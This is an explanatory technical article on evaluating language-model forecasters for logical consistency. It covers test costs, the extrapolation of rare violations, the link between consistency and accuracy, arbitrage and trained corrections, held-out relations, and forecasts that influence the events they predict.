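The published experiments took fairly little money and computing time. Fluri and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on OpenAI's models for their forecasting and bail tests, and less than $100 on paraphrasing the human-rights cases. Their Leela experiments took a total of 73.5 days on a single graphics processor, or a little over nine days if spread evenly over the eight they had.

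Later tests used many more answers. Paleka and colleagues have ten relations, and one bundle for each adds up to 30 questions, so testing 500 bundles per relation takes about 15,000 forecasts from each model. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers, about 95% of them from GPT-OSS-120B. To save money, they ran the other 14 models only once per question. Yuan and colleagues' test set has 11,472 questions, including the linked ones, so running each one ten times produced almost 115,000 forecasts with web search.

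If a failure occurs once in 10,000 bundles, a tester needs about 30,000 negation pairs for a 95% chance of finding one, or 300,000 answers if they ask each question five times. That would cost $3,000 at an illustrative price of one cent per answer, or $300,000 for a forecaster that searches the web and costs a dollar per answer. Asking each question once and repeating only the suspicious pairs would cut the cost by nearly 80%. Fluri and colleagues expected that failures in stronger models might eventually become so rare that only guided search could find them.

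### Predicting failures beyond the test

No one seems to have published a curve of violations against search budget for language-model forecasters. Paleka and colleagues used a fixed number of bundles, and in their forecasting results, Brown and colleagues compared question writers rather than budgets. We therefore don't know how quickly a longer search would find worse contradictions in a forecaster's predictions.

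A tester could produce this curve from an ordinary experiment by recording the worst retested violation after 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 bundles, for both random and guided search. The horizontal axis should show the number of answers used, including those used for retesting, so that a guided search doesn't look efficient merely because it tests fewer bundles.

There are methods for extrapolating other rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimated how likely a model was to give dangerous chemical or biological information in answer to each of many questions. A question might produce such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, so one safe answer reveals little about the risk. The probability is more informative, and the highest probabilities in a small sample of questions can indicate how high they will go in a larger one.

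Let Q(n) be the probability level that only one question in n exceeds. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, and it estimates that factor from the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

A tester could adapt the method to consistency by estimating the probability that a fresh set of answers to a bundle breaks the tolerance. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 bundles, 10 have at least a 1% chance of this, and one has at least a 5% chance.

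| One bundle in | −ln Q | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1.27 | 28% |

The last two rows are predictions, made by multiplying −ln Q by 0.65 at each step. They suggest that the worst of 100,000 bundles would fail about 28% of the time, although no bundle in the sample failed nearly that often.

Jones and colleagues tested their method by using samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. A tenfold error is large, but the method can still show whether a failure is likely to appear.

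They also used it to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many questions from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The choice was correct 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was correct 79% of the time. Someone testing forecasters for consistency has to make the same choice when picking a model to write the questions.

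*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related approach. It estimates the share F of questions whose risk is below a chosen limit, then calculates the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds the limit as 1 − Fⁿ. The test used 30% of its 7,725 questions to make the estimate and the rest to check it.

Both methods deal with harmful or misaligned answers, and applying them to contradictory forecasts would raise further problems. The bundles in the sample must resemble those the forecaster will face later, but a guided search deliberately makes them different. Jones and colleagues add that optimization can find failures too rare to matter in use and miss others by searching in the wrong place.

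The extrapolation also assumes that the worst failures continue the pattern of the milder ones. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo's negation errors included a separate group of very large violations, many of them caused by misreading the word "not". If a fault like that affects one bundle in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 bundles will probably not include it, and the fitted curve can't predict it.

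## What failing or passing the checks shows

A tester usually wants to draw a broader conclusion from a forecaster's violations, such as that the forecaster is inaccurate or that retraining has made it more coherent. The strength of the evidence for such conclusions depends a lot on which logical relation the tester used.

### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues checked whether more consistent forecasters also have better Brier scores. They calculated each forecaster's average violation on each relation and average Brier score on questions that had already resolved, then correlated the two across forecasters. Lower is better on both measures, so a correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

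| Relation | Arbitrage, market questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, market questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
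| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Forecasters that were more consistent on the two conditional relations also tended to be more accurate, on both sets of questions and under both metrics. For negation, this held only on the market questions. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more on negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate. This may be because a forecaster can pass the negation check by staying close to 50%, which the conditional relation penalizes. The correlation with accuracy also depended on the metric. For expected evidence on market questions, the same forecasts gave a correlation of 0.20 with one metric and 0.77 with the other.

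These figures come from few forecasters. The paper lists 15, built from eight models, most of which appear both with and without step-by-step reasoning. If 14 of them entered the calculation and were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.92 would run from 0.76 to 0.97. For the negation check, the interval would run from 0.10 to 0.86 on market questions and from −0.75 to 0.21 on news questions. The real uncertainty is larger, because forecasters built on the same model aren't independent. The data therefore show no sign that the negation check helps on news questions, but they don't show that it misleads either.

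The researchers also left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. They reasoned that including forecasters that were both bad and inconsistent would have made their case look stronger than it was. The precaution is fair, but it means the correlations apply only to forecasters that beat this baseline, which a tester can't assume of a new forecaster they know nothing about.

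Better models may be better at everything, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. For comparison, they correlated Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. If general ability, as MMLU measures it, were the only link between consistency and accuracy, the correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with MMLU errors, so it couldn't exceed those figures. The correlations for the conditional relation are far above both limits. Those for negation are barely above the limit on market questions and well below it on news questions, so general ability could account for nearly all of negation's apparent value.

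MMLU is a crude measure of ability, though, and the Brier score also has problems. A strong model with older training data can get a worse score than a weaker model that knows more recent news. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues add that questions written from news articles often contain shortcuts. On one such set, made by Hui Dai and colleagues, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the answers right. The news questions in the consistency study came from a similar process, so Brier scores on them may partly measure how well a model can guess answers from the way the questions are written. This could be why most of the correlations are lower for the news questions.

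The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives little credit for skill on rare events. The *Pitfalls* paper describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster that predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. One that knows nothing about the rare events but cuts its error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10. The arbitrage metric would tend to favour the first forecaster because it is most sensitive to errors near 0 and 1. The two measures can therefore rank forecasters differently even when both work as intended.

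No one seems to have repeated the comparison with a large set of newer models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured consistency on nested thresholds and mutually exclusive outcomes, but most of the models it tested did extremely well on both, so their scores can't separate good forecasters from mediocre ones. To use consistency as a stand-in for accuracy, a tester should choose relations that current models still fail, and conditional questions have the best record so far.

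### Prompting for one relation

If consistency reflects a coherent picture of the world, then making a forecaster more consistent on one relation should help with the others. Fluri and colleagues tested this with prompts in 2023. In the negation prompt, they told the model to first write the opposite of the question and then answer both together, so it would reason about the same pair of questions whether it was asked about an event or its negation. In the paraphrase prompt, they told the model to reduce the question to a standard wording and answer that instead.

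| Share of strong violations | Negation (175 bundles) | Paraphrase (104) | Bayes' rule (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase prompt | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, paraphrase prompt | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |

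The negation prompt clearly helped with negation. Both models got worse on paraphrase, but for GPT-4 the change was from 13 bundles to 18, which could easily be chance. One model improved on Bayes' rule and the other got worse. The paraphrase prompt didn't help with paraphrase, because the models often didn't arrive at the same standard wording, and perhaps because the instructions confused them.

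Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence that consistency on one relation doesn't carry over to others. That seems right, because the prompt gave the models a procedure for handling negations but nothing to make their probability estimates for the events more stable.

### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

The ArbitrageForecaster of Paleka and colleagues tests the same idea with arithmetic instead of instructions. It works as follows for a single question.

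1. The system asks GPT-4o-mini for the probability of the event. Suppose the answer is 50%.
2. It writes a linked question, such as the negation, and asks about that separately. Suppose the answer is 60%, which implies 40% for the event.
3. It finds the consistent forecasts that the trader in the arbitrage metric would choose. For negation, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 40% means odds of about 0.67. Their geometric mean is about 0.82, which corresponds to a probability of 45%.
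4. It returns 45% as the forecast for the event.
5. If it is using more than one relation, it repeats the correction with the next one, starting from 45%. The current forecast gets more weight each time, because it already includes information from the earlier questions.
6. For a depth of 2, the system runs the whole procedure again, but uses its own corrected forecasts in place of GPT-4o-mini's. Greater depths repeat this.

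The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent, even on the relation used to correct them. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system corrects the first question using the second and returns about 55%. But when asked the second question, it corrects that using the third and returns about 65%, so the gap is still ten points. Increasing the depth blends more wordings into each answer, and Paleka and colleagues prove that the violations shrink to zero if the corrected forecasts converge as the depth increases. They expected negation to work best, since negating a question twice gives back nearly the same question.

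Using all ten relations would take 49 language model calls per question, 21 to make forecasts and 28 to write the linked questions. At depth r this becomes 49ʳ calls, so even with a cheap model, one question would cost about two cents at depth 1 and about $2,500 at depth 4. The researchers therefore tried only negation, paraphrase, negation and paraphrase together, and expected evidence. For expected evidence, they applied four corrections in a row, each with a new related event, instead of nesting them.

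The table gives the share of news bundles that failed the arbitrage limit after four levels or four corrections.

| | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 44% | 6% | 53% |
| Paraphrase | 27% | 17% | 3% | 2% | 18% |
| Consequence | 10% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Or | 13% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 25% | 28% | 21% | 20% |
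| And | 20% | 65% | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| And-or | 38% | 66% | 39% | 47% | 35% |
| But | 75% | 91% | 79% | 97% | 68% |
| Conditional | 88% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 87% |
| Chained conditional | 85% | 93% | 84% | 94% | 74% |
| Average violation, all relations | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting with negation cut negation failures from 43% to 9%, but "and" failures rose from 20% to 65% and the forecasts became less accurate. All of the loss in accuracy came at the first level, where the Brier score rose to 0.204.

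Paleka and colleagues don't explain why "and" got so much worse, but a bad forecast for a clumsily worded negation could be the cause. Suppose the model gives 30% to each of two events and 15% to both happening, which is acceptable. It also gives 70% to the negation of each single event, so those forecasts need no correction. But it misreads the negation of the compound question, "Will at least one of these fail to happen?", and gives it 20%, which implies an 80% chance of both events happening. The correction combines 15% with 80% and returns 46%. This makes the forecasts for the compound event and its negation consistent, but the "and" check fails because 46% is higher than the 30% for either event alone.

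Expected evidence did much better. The average violation fell on all ten relations, and the Brier score improved from 0.185 to 0.173. But the share of negation bundles over the limit rose from 43% to 53%, while the average negation violation fell from 0.036 to 0.025. The correction evidently removed some large contradictions and left more bundles slightly over the limit. Whether negation seems to have improved therefore depends on which measure is reported.

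The better Brier score may come from averaging many forecasts rather than from consistency. The expected-evidence version combines 13 forecasts per answer, and the paraphrase version, which improved about as much, combines 16. Averaging many noisy forecasts usually improves accuracy, whether or not a rule of probability guides the averaging. Paleka and colleagues conclude only that they saw no reliable gain in accuracy or on relations the correction did not use. They suggest comparing the expected-evidence version with a model that simply reasons through the same related questions before it answers.

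### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

An arithmetic correction gives both sides of a contradiction equal weight or weights them by a fixed rule. Yuan and colleagues instead had a second model read the reasoning behind each forecast and decide how to resolve the contradiction. For example, one forecast about an election might rest on how a party chooses its candidate, and a linked forecast might rest on the state of the economy. The second model can take both arguments into account.

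They took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, and trained it on groups of linked questions. Its input was the text of every question in a group, with the initial forecasts and reasoning from GPT-5.1. Training minimized a sum of three terms with nearly equal weights:

0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × squared change from the initial forecasts + 0.33 × consistency penalty.

The Brier term used only the original questions. The middle term kept the model's forecasts from moving too far from GPT-5.1's. The penalty measured violations the same way the test did. The researchers trained the model on events that had resolved before March 2026 and tested it on questions released from May to July.

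The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the three types of violation fell by 82% to 90%. The typical negation gap shrank from 22 points to about 7, and the typical partition gap from 47 points to about 15. Each figure is an average over three training runs, which gave similar results.

The forecasts for the negated questions improved even more, with the Brier score falling from 0.176 to 0.141 after training. Before training, GPT-5.1 did worse on the negated questions than on the originals, where it scored 0.152, although a consistent forecaster would get the same score on an event and its negation. If GPT-4o-mini has the same weakness, that would help explain why correcting its forecasts with negations made them less accurate.

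Yuan and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones and with versions that lacked one of its parts. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in Brier score from the full method. Values below 0.05 are conventionally considered statistically significant.

| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Nested-chain violations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% | |
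| Without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% | 0.70 |
| With ten runs of one question instead of linked questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% | 0.78 |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% | 0.0002 |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 revising one forecast at a time | −5.8% | −18% | −2% | 0.17 |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | 0.0014 |
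| GPT-5.1 revising the whole group under the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | 0.0006 |

They also tried two purely statistical corrections. Pulling each forecast towards the average of its group barely changed the Brier score, and pushing forecasts away from 50% made it 1.7% worse.

The paper presents the method as a way to get both consistency and accuracy, and no alternative in the table matches it on both. But the table doesn't show that consistency caused the gain in accuracy. The Brier score stayed about the same when the consistency penalty was removed, and also when the linked questions were removed. Removing the reasoning lost most of the gain in accuracy, though violations still fell by about 80%. A plain average of ten runs wasn't significantly less accurate than the full method. The accuracy seems to come from a trained reader weighing the evidence, and the consistency mostly from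 the penalty.

When GPT-5.1 was given the rules and revised the whole group of forecasts, the results satisfied every rule but were worse than the contradictory forecasts it started with. It probably changed some numbers just to make the totals add up, despite instructions not to.

### Keeping some relations back

Yuan and colleagues trained on negations, partitions and nested chains, and tested on new questions of the same three types. They had no held-out relation, which is one that a tester uses to check a forecaster but not to train or correct it. Their results therefore don't show whether the corrected forecasts would satisfy other relations, such as the conditional relation.

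The version trained without linked questions comes closest to a held-out test. It was trained on outcomes and on repeated forecasts of the same question, so its training included no partitions. Its partition errors still fell by 57%, compared with 21% from averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1. On negations and nested chains it did no better than averaging, so noise reduction may explain those gains. The partition result is better evidence that a model can become more coherent by learning to forecast well.

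*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tests this more broadly. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The training rewarded accuracy and good probabilities but not consistency, so all ten of Paleka and colleagues' relations were held out.

| Average arbitrage violation | Before training | After training |
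|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| Expected evidence | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |

Violations fell on nine relations and rose by 46% on negation. The overall reduction was 15% on this metric and 4% on the frequentist one. The paper's main text gives these reductions as 44% and 19%, which don't match its detailed results. The model became a much better forecaster, but the two relations that best tracked accuracy across models in the earlier study improved only modestly. Differences between models are evidently a poor guide to what happens when one model improves.

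So anyone who trains or corrects a forecaster for consistency should hold back some relations for testing, and it matters which ones. Suppose someone had corrected GPT-4o-mini with negation and held back only consequence and "or". They would have seen failures fall from 10% to 3% on consequence and from 13% to 4% on "or", and concluded that the correction worked in general. Holding back "and" or the conditional relation would have shown the opposite.

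A held-out relation should also not follow from the relations used in training. Suppose event A implies event B. Then "A", "B without A" and "not B" form a partition. If the forecasts for these three add up to 1, and the forecasts for B and "not B" do too, then the forecast for B equals the forecast for A plus that for "B without A", so it can't be lower than the forecast for A. A forecaster that has fully learned negations and partitions will therefore also get nested thresholds right, and testing it on them would reveal little. The conditional relation is a better one to hold out, because neither negations nor partitions constrain forecasts for questions of the form "Q given P".

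The tester should rarely look at the held-out results. If a developer tries twenty versions of a correction and keeps the one that does best on the held-out relation, that relation has become part of the training, and a fair test requires a different one. The report on the final version should give the average violation and failure rate for every relation, and the Brier score on resolved questions. Paleka and colleagues also suggest drawing a few relations at random for each training question, which would cover many relations without checking all of them every time. That would probably reduce overfitting, but it leaves fewer relations to hold out.

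### Finding the forecast that is wrong

A violation doesn't show which forecast is wrong, but for negations, partitions and nested chains, moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set always reduces their total squared distance from the true probabilities, because the true probabilities are consistent too. In Yuan and colleagues' election example, the forecasts are 40% and 50%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, moving both forecasts to 45% reduces the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.025, even though it makes the first forecast, which was right, less accurate.

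That guarantee is of little use to someone who cares about only one of the questions. On the original questions in Yuan and colleagues' test, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. To do better, a tester needs a reason to trust one forecast over another. The reasoning behind the forecasts may provide one, for instance if it shows that a forecast relies on an outdated poll. More linked questions can also help. If one forecast conflicts with five others that are consistent with each other, it is the most likely to be wrong, although the five could share a mistake.

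### Passing by betting on one future

A forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong, even when its answers aren't trivial. In *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 that has to predict political and economic events in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates the chance of each event under either winner and averages them, while a gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain.

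Suppose each party has a 50% chance of winning, and a policy has a 90% chance of passing under a Republican president and a 10% chance under a Democrat. The honest forecast is 50%, with a Brier score of 0.25. The gambler assumes a Republican win and says 90%. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if the Republican wins and 0.73 if the Democrat wins. The average is 0.41, far worse than the honest forecaster's score. But the gambler has a 50% chance of looking very skilled on hundreds of questions at once.

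The gambler's forecasts would also pass every consistency check, because they all describe a single possible future. The best defence is to score forecasts from several separate periods, so that no single event decides most of the answers. The *Pitfalls* paper says it is unclear whether language models behave like this, since they aren't very consistent. If training makes them more consistent, that reason for doubt gets weaker.

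### Forecasts that influence events

All of these checks assume that a forecast doesn't affect the event it predicts. Fluri and colleagues warn that their method doesn't work as it stands when forecasts do affect events, because it collects separate forecasts as if none of them had any effect. That assumption is harmless in an experiment whose forecasts nobody reads, but not for a forecaster that governments or investors follow.

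Suppose a widely trusted forecaster publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail this month. Depositors stay calm, and the chance really is 5%. If the forecaster had published 80%, many depositors would have withdrawn their money, and the chance would have been 80%. Both forecasts are fixed points, Fluri and colleagues' term for forecasts that remain accurate after people react to them. If g(p) is the chance of failure once the forecaster has published p, a fixed point is a value of p for which g(p) = p.

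Suppose a tester asks in one conversation whether the bank will fail and in another whether it will survive, and the forecaster answers 5% and 20%. Each answer would have been accurate if the forecaster had published it alone, because the two belong to different fixed points. They still look badly inconsistent together, since they total 25% instead of 100%.

Some forecasts have the opposite effect. A warning about an epidemic may lead people to get vaccinated, so a higher forecast makes the outbreak less likely. If g(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, an outbreak has a 90% chance when the published forecast is zero and a 10% chance when it is 100%. Only a forecast of 50% stays accurate once it is published. If a forecaster expects a 90% chance when it publishes nothing, and then publishes that number, the forecast will be wrong because people will respond by getting vaccinated.

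A tester can adapt the checks by stating in every question which forecast the public will see. "If we publish a 5% chance of failure, how likely is the bank to fail?" and "If we publish a 5% chance of failure, how likely is it to survive?" should have answers that add up to 100%. Repeating the first question with other published figures gives the forecaster's estimate of g(p). The tester can then check that the number the forecaster publishes is a fixed point of that estimate. If there are several fixed points, the check doesn't determine which one the forecaster should publish. In the bank example, 5% and 80% are equally accurate, but the choice between them decides whether the bank is likely to survive.
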